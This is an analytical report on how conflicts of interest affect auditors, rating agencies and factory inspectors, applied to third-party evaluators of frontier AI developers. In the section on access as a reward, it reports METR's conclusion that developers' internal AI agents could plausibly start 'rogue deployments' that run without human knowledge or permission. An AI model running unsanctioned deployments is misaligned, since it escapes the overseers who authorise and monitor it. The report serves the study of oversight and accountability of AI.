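Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, deals more directly with opinion shopping. Suppose a software company signs a five-year contract and wants to record all the revenue at once, but its auditor objects. The finance director calls another firm, and a partner there says the treatment looks acceptable. The company then dismisses its auditor and hires the second firm.

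The company has to report the change of auditor within four business days. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, it must state whether the old auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed, and whether the board or one of its committees approved the decision. It must also disclose any unfavourable opinion from the last two financial years, and any disagreement that the auditor would have mentioned in its own report if the two sides had not resolved it. The company therefore can't leave out the dispute over the software contract just because the auditor eventually gave in. It must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and disclose if the auditor refuses to write one.

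Under Item 304, a company that changes auditors must also disclose any consultation it had with the new auditor, before appointing it, about how to account for a particular transaction or what type of opinion the auditor might give. Written advice always counts, and oral advice counts if it was an important factor in the company's decision. The company must also disclose any consultation on a matter that was in dispute with the old auditor. It must summarise the new auditor's advice and state whether it also consulted the old one.

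A company can't avoid the rule by using an intermediary. The version that once applied to small businesses, available from the legal website Chan Robles, also covers consultations by "someone on its behalf". JD Supra reports that the rule covers the last two financial years and the months up to the day the company engages the new firm, so waiting for the financial year to end doesn't avoid it either.

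A company with nothing to disclose can say so in one sentence. In a filing that the legal training organisation PLI reproduced, a company that had engaged PwC in September 2008 stated that it had not consulted PwC on any of these matters during the previous two years or since.

Unlike the rules on interviewing arbitrators, Item 304 makes public what a candidate said about the likely outcome. But it covers only the firm the company hired. If the finance director called four firms and chose the most accommodating, investors would learn about only one of the calls, so they could not correct for the selection. A general conversation about how strict a firm is could also fall outside the rule, as long as nobody mentions a specific transaction or the likely opinion.

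### Enron and the rules for long engagements

Most of these rules apply when a company appoints or changes its auditor, but a company can also become too close to an auditor it never changes. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited the energy company Enron since Enron's formation in 1985. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee. When Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

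Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits for years, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Its auditor, Andersen, which had destroyed audit documents, collapsed the following year. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The EU tightened its audit rules in 2014, after the financial crisis. The table compares the main rules for listed companies.

| Subject | United States | European Union | Main threat |
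|---|---|---|---|
| Non-audit services | Ban on bookkeeping, internal audit and other listed services | Similar ban; fees for permitted services capped at 70% of average audit fees over three years | Extra income; checking one's own work |
| Partner rotation | Lead partner leaves after five years and stays away for five | Key partners leave after seven years and stay away for three | Goodwill and commitment to past opinions |
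| Firm rotation | None | After 10 years; countries may allow up to 20 with a tender or 24 with joint auditors | The same, and fear of losing the client |
| Jobs at the client | One-year wait before senior financial posts | Two-year wait for key partners before senior posts | Hope of a job |
| Fee dependence | No fixed percentage | Review when one client provides over 15% of a firm's fees for three years | Fear of losing the client |
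| Inspection | Yearly for the largest firms, otherwise at least every three years | At least every three or six years, depending on the clients | Lenient or careless work from any cause |

The bans on non-audit services address two concerns. A firm that earns more from consulting than from the audit may review the accounts less strictly to keep the consulting work. A firm that provides other services may also have to check its own work. The PCAOB's rules give the example of an auditor that designed its client's internal controls, and treat such an auditor as not independent. Before the audit committee approves permitted services related to internal controls, the auditor must describe them to the committee in writing and discuss how they might affect its independence. An auditor is also not independent if it earns a contingent fee from the client, even for a separate service.

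Rotation counters the friendly relations and past commitments that build up over time. A new partner has no earlier opinion to defend and can question an accounting method that the last partner accepted for years. Replacing the whole firm goes further by removing the old partner's colleagues, who might be reluctant to contradict him. It also gives the outgoing firm a reason to be careful, since a competitor will soon look at its work.

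Some of these rules would have made little difference at Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so no limit based on the whole firm's income would have applied. Enron mattered far more to David Duncan, the partner who led the audit, and to his Houston office. Duncan had led the audit only since 1997, so a five-year limit on lead partners would not have removed him before the collapse. A ten-year limit on firms would have required Enron to replace Andersen in the mid-1990s. The ban on non-audit services would have ended Andersen's internal audit work for Enron and probably eliminated much of the $27 million in non-audit fees.

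Limits on fee dependence matter more for small audit firms. IESBA's international code of ethics for accountants sets a threshold for public-interest clients at 15% of the firm's total fees. If one client's fees exceed it for two years in a row, an outside accountant may have to review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. If they stay above it for five years, the firm must normally resign. The EU uses the same threshold, but there the client's audit committee discusses the risk with the auditor after three years. If the fees remain above 15%, the committee may let the auditor continue for at most two more years.

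A 15% limit would be hard for AI evaluators to meet. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients paying equal amounts to stay below it, and there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. Most such evaluators would have to find other income or other kinds of client.

Inspection differs from the other rules because it examines the audit work itself. The PCAOB's inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They can find a lenient audit without knowing whether friendship, fear of losing the client or carelessness caused it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

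Inspectors also find that firms don't always follow the independence rules. The deficiencies listed in a European Commission report on 2019–2021, which EU Monitor summarises, include auditors' failure to sufficiently assess the non-audit services provided to their audit clients. The firm is often the first to judge its own conflicts, so a ban depends on that judgement until an inspector checks it.

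### Evidence on rotation

The case for replacing long-serving audit firms is weaker than Enron suggests. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared American companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with similar companies that it had not. Fraud was more common in the first three years of an auditor's tenure, and they found no sign that it was more common when tenure was long. New auditors know less about a company, so managers may find them easier to deceive. But troubled companies also change auditors more often, which could produce the same pattern even if new auditors were just as good.

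Andersen's collapse provided a better test, because it forced all of the firm's clients to find a new auditor, whatever condition they were in. Jennifer Blouin, Barbara Grein and Brian Rountree compared clients that followed their old Andersen team to another firm with clients that switched to a new team. They looked at accruals, the adjustments for income and costs that have not yet turned into cash, because managers can use them to make profits look better. Among companies with extreme accruals, neither group's accounts improved significantly. If a new audit team were very valuable, the companies that switched to one should have improved more.

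Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms, normally after nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less. They more than recovered the discount in later years. Reported profits were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's tenure. Even with the extra hours, the new firms seem to have needed several years to learn what their predecessors knew.

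Rotating the partner costs less than changing firms, because the firm keeps its files and most of the team. Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied partner rotation in China, where they could see the corrections that auditors demanded before a company published its accounts. Auditors demanded more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have wanted to correct errors before a successor found them. In the United States, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used the PCAOB's confidential data and found little sign that rotation improved audits. Audit quality didn't decline over a partner's term, and it didn't clearly rise when a new partner took over.

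These studies do not show that long relationships are harmless. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on imperfect evidence from accruals, later corrections or official accusations. A modest benefit from a new auditor's fresh perspective could also cancel out a modest loss of knowledge, leaving an average effect near zero. And an average effect is a poor guide to rare disasters. A rule that prevented one failure like Enron's every twenty years might be worthwhile and still have no visible effect in a sample of several thousand ordinary audits.

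But they do make compulsory firm rotation hard to recommend on the evidence. When the US government's audit office surveyed large accounting firms in 2003, nearly all expected first-year audits to cost over 20% more than later ones. The firms opposed rotation and so had a reason to estimate high, but the Italian hours are close to their estimate. The PCAOB considered compulsory firm rotation again in 2011 and later dropped the idea. The EU adopted it in 2014, partly for reasons that had little to do with auditors' loyalty to their clients. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* lists the reform's aims, including more competition in a market that four large firms dominate.

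### Evidence on non-audit services

Research on consulting work is just as mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress, where a lenient auditor could greatly help a client by not warning that it might fail. Auditors who earned more from services other than the audit were no less likely to give the warning. The researchers suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

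Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to reach a target. Other researchers soon found that some of their results depended on how fees and accruals were measured.

Different services may also have different effects. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz examined companies that later corrected their accounts and found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing financial computer systems or for internal audit, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought more unclassified services made more corrections, while those that paid their auditor more for tax work made fewer, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful about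 the company from that work.

The three studies can't settle what the bans achieved, because they all used data from before the bans and because companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from those that don't. But the argument for banning internal audit work doesn't depend entirely on these studies. An investor who learns that a company's auditor also designed its controls has good reason to doubt the auditor's judgement, even if most auditors in that position behave well. The SEC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), is meant to ensure that auditors are independent "both in fact and in appearance". The ban does more for the appearance of independence than researchers have been able to show it does for independence in fact.

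The evidence for inspection is somewhat better. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, and found that the first group gave more warnings that companies might not survive and reported more weaknesses in companies' controls. The countries differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that auditors become stricter when someone other than the client may read their files.

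### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has applied similar rules in a field much closer to AI evaluation. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires them to undergo an independent compliance audit at least once a year "at their own expense".

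Many of the conditions come directly from financial audit. The auditor must not have provided non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to providing none for 12 months afterwards. The same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor publishes a declaration of interests and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so.

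The platform chooses the auditor, however, and Article 37 doesn't require an independent board committee to make the choice. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform checks whether a candidate is independent, for instance by reviewing earlier contracts between the two. The firm that audits the platform's accounts may also do the DSA audit. Such a firm may stand to lose much more than the DSA audit fee if it upsets the client. The EU also didn't create an inspector to review these auditors' files, as the PCAOB does for financial audits.

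Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the audits. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, which KPMG staff wrote, reports that 18 of the 19 audits ended in an adverse or qualified opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* reports that content moderation received the most negative opinions in the following round. KPMG has an interest in presenting its profession as strict, but anyone can check the opinions in the published reports.

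But a platform can fail overall because of a few duties out of dozens, and auditors were much more lenient on the most important duties. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. Albert read all nineteen reports and found that most conclusions on these articles were positive, some with comments. Only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative ones. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and had a policy for each risk. A platform could do both well and still miss a serious danger.

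The former judge and legal scholar Daniel Holznagel thinks that auditors avoided the main question. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), he describes how EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Where the law was vague, EY checked Facebook against Meta's own definitions. Meta had decided that answering a complaint "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours, and that a user posted illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY explained that one of Meta's definitions was too lenient.

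The delegated regulation partly encourages this by having auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that audits under the Act are meant to establish whether a platform obeyed the law, not whether it met its own targets. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the established audit systems they surveyed in the United States had specific standards, such as the federal one for organic food. Without such standards, an auditor who wants to be strict has to defend a personal reading of the law to a paying client. The audits did at least make Meta's definitions public, so regulators and researchers can now criticise them.

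Auditors also limited what they examined. EY stated that it expressed no opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their TikTok and LinkedIn reports. Yet recommendation algorithms are among the main sources of the risks in question. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the same nineteen platforms' reports and found significant difficulties in verifying what platforms disclose about themselves.

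The largest gaps in the audits appeared where the European Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both firms argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes the large firms had recommended this approach in many such cases. Holznagel sees no basis for it in Article 37. Albert suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. If so, they were protecting themselves more than their clients, and rules on independence from the client would not have prevented this.

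X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave its conclusions even though the Commission was investigating X as well, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X had chosen and paid FTI, as the other platforms had their auditors, so payment by the client does not always produce a mild report. X may also have complied less well than the other platforms.

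X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the investigation and the unclear law. For the second round, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert sees the change as an attempt to escape a critical auditor. X could have had other reasons, such as price, and nobody outside the two companies knows what they discussed beforehand. But the group had published its position, so X could predict how BDO would treat these duties without asking.

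An American company that changed its financial auditor in this way would have had to report any serious disagreement and ask the old auditor for a letter. Article 37 requires neither. Of the other 18 platforms, only AliExpress changed auditors between the two rounds. The ten-year limit will not force the others to change until the 2030s.

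## How payment and repeat business affect findings

Every firm that audits platforms could see that X replaced FTI after a critical report. Whatever X's reasons, an auditor that hopes to keep a client for years could reasonably take the case as a warning. The warning is stronger when the client is worth more to the auditor, a relationship the economist Linda DeAngelo analyzed for financial audits in 1981.

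### What a client is worth to its auditor

Auditors often charged new clients less for the first audit than it cost to perform, a practice called *low-balling*. American regulators worried that an auditor who had lost money in the first year would go easy on the client to recover the loss. DeAngelo agreed that such an auditor had something to lose, but argued that the regulators had confused cause and effect. Auditors bid low because an existing client is profitable, and the money they give up at the start is gone whatever they report later.

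An existing client is profitable because changing auditors is expensive for both sides. A new auditor has to learn how the company works, which adds a start-up cost K to the yearly cost A of the audit. The company bears a switching cost S, such as the staff time spent explaining its accounting system again. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than A before the company would save money by switching. Economists call this yearly excess over A a *rent*.

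Let F be the current auditor's yearly fee, B the first fee a new auditor would charge, and r the interest rate. Two conditions determine the rent.

- The company stays as long as F is no higher than B + S, since from the second year onwards it would pay F in either case. The auditor in place charges as much as it can, so F = B + S.
- Newcomers underbid each other until the first-year loss uses up all the later rents. That loss is A + K − B. A rent of F − A a year, starting next year and continuing indefinitely, is worth (F − A)/r today, so A + K − B = (F − A)/r.

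Replacing B with F − S in the second equation and solving for the rent gives

F − A = r(K + S)/(1 + r).

Suppose A = 100, K = 60, S = 50 and r = 10%. The rent is then 0.1 × 110/1.1 = 10 a year.

| | Auditor's cost | Fee | Auditor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 160 | 60 | −100 |
| Each later year | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The later rents are worth 10/0.1 = 100, the same as the first-year loss. The company would neither gain nor lose by leaving, because a newcomer would cost it 60 in fees and 50 in disruption. Its threat to leave is therefore credible.

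Now suppose the auditor finds a serious problem, and reporting it would raise the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points. The auditor would expect to lose 30% of 100, or 30, which is three years' rent.

A fee that does not depend on the results leaves this incentive intact. The company can agree to pay 110 this year whatever the auditor concludes, but the expected loss of 30 comes entirely from later years, which no contract covers yet. The OpenAI and Apollo Research rules against contingent fees are useful, since a bonus for a clean report would strengthen the incentive, but they do not reduce this expected loss.

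A ban on low first fees would not help either. If newcomers had to charge the full 160, the current auditor could raise its fee to 210 before the company would save money by switching, and the auditor's yearly rent would grow from 10 to 110. In practice the company would bargain, and newcomers would probably compete by offering free extra work.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that all auditors are equally competent, that the relationship lasts indefinitely, and that an auditor can cut its costs as soon as it loses a client. A fixed limit on the relationship's length would reduce the rents at stake, and none would remain in the final year. A small AI evaluator can't cut its costs immediately because it has researchers on salary. If the yearly cost of 100 continued for one more year after a dismissal, the adverse finding in the example would cost the auditor about 57 instead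 of 30.

Start-up and switching costs are probably high in AI evaluation. An embedded evaluator has to learn a developer's internal tools and pass its security checks, and the developer has to spare engineers to explain things. A free or cheap pilot can work like a low first fee. The evaluator loses money on it but has a large advantage over rivals when the developer wants a second assessment.

### Several clients and a reputation

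An auditor with many clients must also consider how the others would react if a lenient report were exposed. Suppose each other client is worth 100, the chance of exposure is 10%, and exposure would drive away half of them. Leniency then has an expected cost of 5 per other client. If leniency would save the auditor 30, an auditor with three other clients would gain from it, because the expected cost is only 15. With six other clients the expected cost equals the saving, and with nine the auditor does better by reporting the problem.

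The rent from one client gives the auditor a reason to please that client, but the rents from all its other clients give it a reason to protect its reputation, because it would lose them if it lost that reputation. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, bases a general theory of audit quality on this second effect and treats the spreading of fee income over several clients as the key private incentive.

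This protection is weaker for AI evaluators, because few of them could find nine comparable clients among the frontier developers. The argument also assumes that the other clients would want to leave a lenient auditor. Listed companies would, because investors who distrust the auditor will also distrust the companies' accounts. An AI developer that is not legally required to admit evaluators has less to lose from a weak report, and might even prefer an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. In that case, a harsh report on one developer could lose the evaluator work with the others.

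Evaluators could strengthen the effect of reputation by finding clients whose interests differ from those of developers, such as insurers, governments or businesses that want to use AI models. These clients would lose money or be embarrassed if a favourable report turned out to be wrong.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

DeAngelo's model explains why an auditor might be lenient but not how often this happens. Bond ratings offer a rare test, because the two main agencies changed who they charged at different times. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

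When only Moody's charged bond issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the economy can't explain why the gap closed, since it would have raised both agencies' ratings of the same bond. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, namely those likely to bring in higher fees and those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

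The effect was modest. An earlier summary of *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) put the average increase in ratings at about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. An increase this small would matter little to the issuers of most bonds, but it matters a great deal for a bond just below the line between safe and speculative investments, and an AI model can be similarly close to a risk threshold.

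These results suggest that issuer payment had an immediate but small effect on ratings. This qualifies the argument that payment cannot have been the main problem because ratings became visibly inflated only decades after issuers began paying. Shopping for ratings on complex bonds could still account for the larger, later effect. The data may also mix the two effects, because once S&P charged issuers, a company could decline to buy a rating it expected to dislike.

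A higher rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same changes at Moody's and S&P and found that, after the agencies began charging issuers, they became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. One possible reason is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has a contract with. If so, S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low because S&P lacked this information.

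The two studies are hard to reconcile. Issuers and agencies may have exchanged more information about bonds with higher fees, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues attribute to conflicts of interest could partly reflect better knowledge. But better information should also reveal bad news, and it is not obvious why it would mainly raise the ratings of weaker bonds. Conflicts of interest and better information probably both affected the ratings. An AI evaluator faces the same trade-off, since a close relationship with a developer can create a conflict of interest but also give the evaluator access to records that an outsider would not see.

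Newer research examines repeat business more directly. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found signs that rating agencies favoured large issuers of mortgage-backed securities. Matthias Efing and Harald Hau found that issuers who gave an agency more business in complex securities received better ratings from it. In DeAngelo's terms, these clients were worth more to the agency. Neither study randomly assigned clients, and big issuers may differ in other ways. Still, both findings fit the idea that a client's future value matters more than the fee for one job.

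### Who pays for factory inspections

Large brands send auditors to the factories that make their goods, to check for child labour, unpaid overtime, blocked fire exits and similar violations. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring global supply chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compares audits under the two arrangements, using data from nearly 17,000 audits.

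Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when someone on the team had audited that factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may not want to report something they overlooked last time. Less experienced or less trained teams also found fewer violations, as did all-male teams.

This study is valuable for AI because a count of violations is much closer to an evaluator's findings than a bond rating is. Its main weakness is that the payer wasn't randomly assigned. A factory that agrees to pay for its own audit may be better run than one whose customer insists on paying, and would then have fewer violations to report. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem by changing the audit arrangements for randomly chosen factories. The supply-chain study also can't show whether the missing violations were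 minor, such as an absent sign, or serious, such as a locked fire exit.

### Unintended bias

An auditor in DeAngelo's model knows that the report should be harsh and weighs the cost of writing it. This description would offend many real auditors. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people who work for one side can judge impartially when they sincerely try.

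Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them. The company's auditors approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors (p = 0.037). The company's auditors also valued disputed items somewhat more favourably, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.081).

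The difference is modest, but only an imaginary client separated the groups. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, they had no real client, no files to examine and no colleagues to review their answers.

Some participants judged the company's accounting before working out their own answer, and others judged it afterwards. The order made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that the first account an evaluator hears biases the result, although reading a proposed figure is quite different from listening to a developer explain away an alarming test.

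In the second experiment, 112 members of the public took part in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two played their agents, who each advised one side on its value. All four read the same documents. The agents first reported publicly to the buyer and seller. Then they wrote down, for the researchers alone, what they really thought the company was worth, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

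The researchers paid some agents a fixed $9, others $3 plus a share that depended on the sale price, and others $3 plus up to $10 that their client could award afterwards as "future business". The last group was in much the same position as an evaluator who hopes for another contract.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Their estimates were biased even though they would have earned more by being accurate. How the agents were paid did not significantly change their private estimates, and agents on a fixed fee were biased too.

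The prospect of future business did change what agents told their clients. About half of the agents with a fixed fee or a share in the price simply endorsed their client's valuation, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. In about two-thirds of the revisions this last group proposed, they advised the client to ask for an even better price, so their lower endorsement rate is weak evidence of independence. They seem to have tried to earn the next job by being useful to the client.

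The agents knew that they might be biased, but they greatly underestimated the amount. When the researchers asked the agents how far their role had shifted their estimates, the sellers' agents said about $0.9 million and the buyers' agents said about $0.1 million. These amounts add up to only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

The third experiment kept the fee at $9 for everyone and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat next to them and exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and friendliness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their client were off by about $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but with so few people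 this difference could be chance (p = 0.11). 57% of the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

These experiments don't show that money doesn't matter. Only 56 people played agents in the second one, about nine for each combination of role and payment, so an effect would have had to be very large to show up. The sums were also tiny compared with a contract on which an organisation's payroll depends. And because every agent had a client, the researchers measured how a role affects judgement, not how well someone hired by neither side would have done.

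Moore and colleagues suggest a reason payment had so little effect on private beliefs. People who know they argued a case for money don't need to believe it, while those who argued it for other reasons may change their beliefs to match what they said. If this is right, an evaluator who works for free because of a good relationship with a developer might be less aware of its own bias than a paid one. The explanation is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that unpaid work is impartial.

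The agents had also defended a position publicly before giving their private view, which could have committed them to it. The experiments have no group that skipped the public report, so they can't separate the effect of this commitment from the effect of the role itself.

In an earlier theoretical paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the general process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Fines and lawsuits can deter an auditor who knowingly hides a problem, but they have little effect on one who sincerely believes there is no problem. Clearer standards, or a second opinion from someone with a different client, could help in both cases.

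### Access as a reward

In some ways, access to unreleased models makes an evaluator more dependent on a developer than money does. An evaluator can look for other funding, but only OpenAI can let it examine OpenAI's unreleased models.

METR has described this dependence unusually openly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report on the whole industry.

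The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and some of its judgements along the way:

- Any company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
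- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies removed several interesting supporting details without such a note.
- In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
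- METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR thinks these concessions did not undermine the result, and wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions". But it also said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that later assessments should have clearer rules on disclosure.

METR concluded in its report that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. An evaluator trying to please its hosts would probably have written something milder. It is also normal scientific practice to leave out a claim that one can't defend.

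However, METR was assessing its own judgement, which the participants in the psychologists' study did badly. Because companies could leave the exercise silently, readers also can't tell whether another company joined and then left when it disliked what METR was finding. If the lack of comparisons keeps readers from telling which company did worst, that company has less reason to improve. One reader concluded in a comment under the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

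DeAngelo's model applies here with little change. METR earned no monetary rent, but it stood to lose future access, which gave it a reason to avoid unflattering findings if they would make another invitation less likely. The arrangement also had start-up costs. METR thanked the companies' staff for their substantial effort in working out a process that had no established template, and each company would have to repeat much of that effort with a new evaluator.

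Developers can also adjust an auditor's access much more finely than its fee. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for giving its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. There is no evidence that OpenAI used these differences to reward anyone, and the assessors are studying different things. But thezvi reports that Transluce's planned second assessment would include more models and deeper access to OpenAI's own tests. An ambitious researcher could want this expanded access much more than a higher fee.

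Free tokens are easier to value. *METR's Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them to METR. Suppose an evaluator has an income of $10 million and uses $2 million worth of free tokens from one developer. That developer supplies a sixth of the evaluator's resources, which would exceed the 15% threshold for fee dependence in financial audit, although the evaluator's accounts might show no payment. An evaluator could address this by publishing the market value of the tokens from each company or by buying tokens with its donors' money, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model in the same way.

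### Shares, jobs and a possible sale

Other ties affect individual researchers more than the organisation. Researchers may hold shares from an earlier job at a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may also receive bonuses linked to its financial performance. The amounts can be large compared with a salary. If a researcher holds $1 million in shares and a damaging report would lower their value by 3%, the researcher would lose $30,000 by writing it.

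Apollo keeps such people out of the evaluation, which solves most of the problem. But its published rule doesn't mention interests in a rival. Someone who owns Anthropic shares might profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. The bias would then be against OpenAI, and an outsider could easily mistake it for rigour.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to control, because they can arise before either side has mentioned a job. Evaluators and developers compete for the same small group of specialists, who move between them in both directions. The four conflict-of-interest rules that Apollo published don't cover later employment, though it published only part of its policy. A two-year waiting period like the one for financial auditors would be a heavy burden on a young AI researcher, because the field changes quickly. It would also make it harder for evaluators to hire, because fewer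 people would accept a job that kept them out of most of the industry afterwards.

The owners of an evaluator can have an even larger interest if a developer might buy it. In November 2026, when OpenAI announced its embedded assessments, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken several times with Goodfire that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand the company's security breaches. This is a press report, not an announcement by either company.

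According to *ITHome's OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese-language summary of the story, people familiar with the matter said that an OpenAI executive had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working together commercially in another way. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Goodfire had raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

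If the report is right, the possible gain from a sale was far greater than any plausible fee for an assessment. A sale at $5 billion would have brought the owners $3.75 billion more than the February valuation. A critical finding that reduced the chance of that sale by one percentage point would have lowered their expected gain by $37.5 million. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside the companies knows whether a sale is still possible or how a finding would affect it.

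Several facts make the case less alarming. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests it isn't desperate to please OpenAI. Its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, so it has less of an official verdict to soften. According to ITHome, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. But ties to two rivals don't necessarily cancel out, and Goodfire needs good relations with all the developers it plans to sell its technology to.

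There are also personal links. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. This illustrates how talks about a purchase, a partnership and a person's research can overlap, though it is not evidence of bias. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on ownership doesn't cover the period when a developer and an evaluator are still discussing a price.

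Goodfire may not be the only case. In October 2026, *Protos' OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relayed another report by The Information, that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor it had already worked with. Developers need such a firm's skills, which is a legitimate reason to buy it. But the public would lose an outside auditor, and the remaining auditors would learn that a good relationship with a developer can lead to a very profitable sale.

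### Whether evaluators should accept fees

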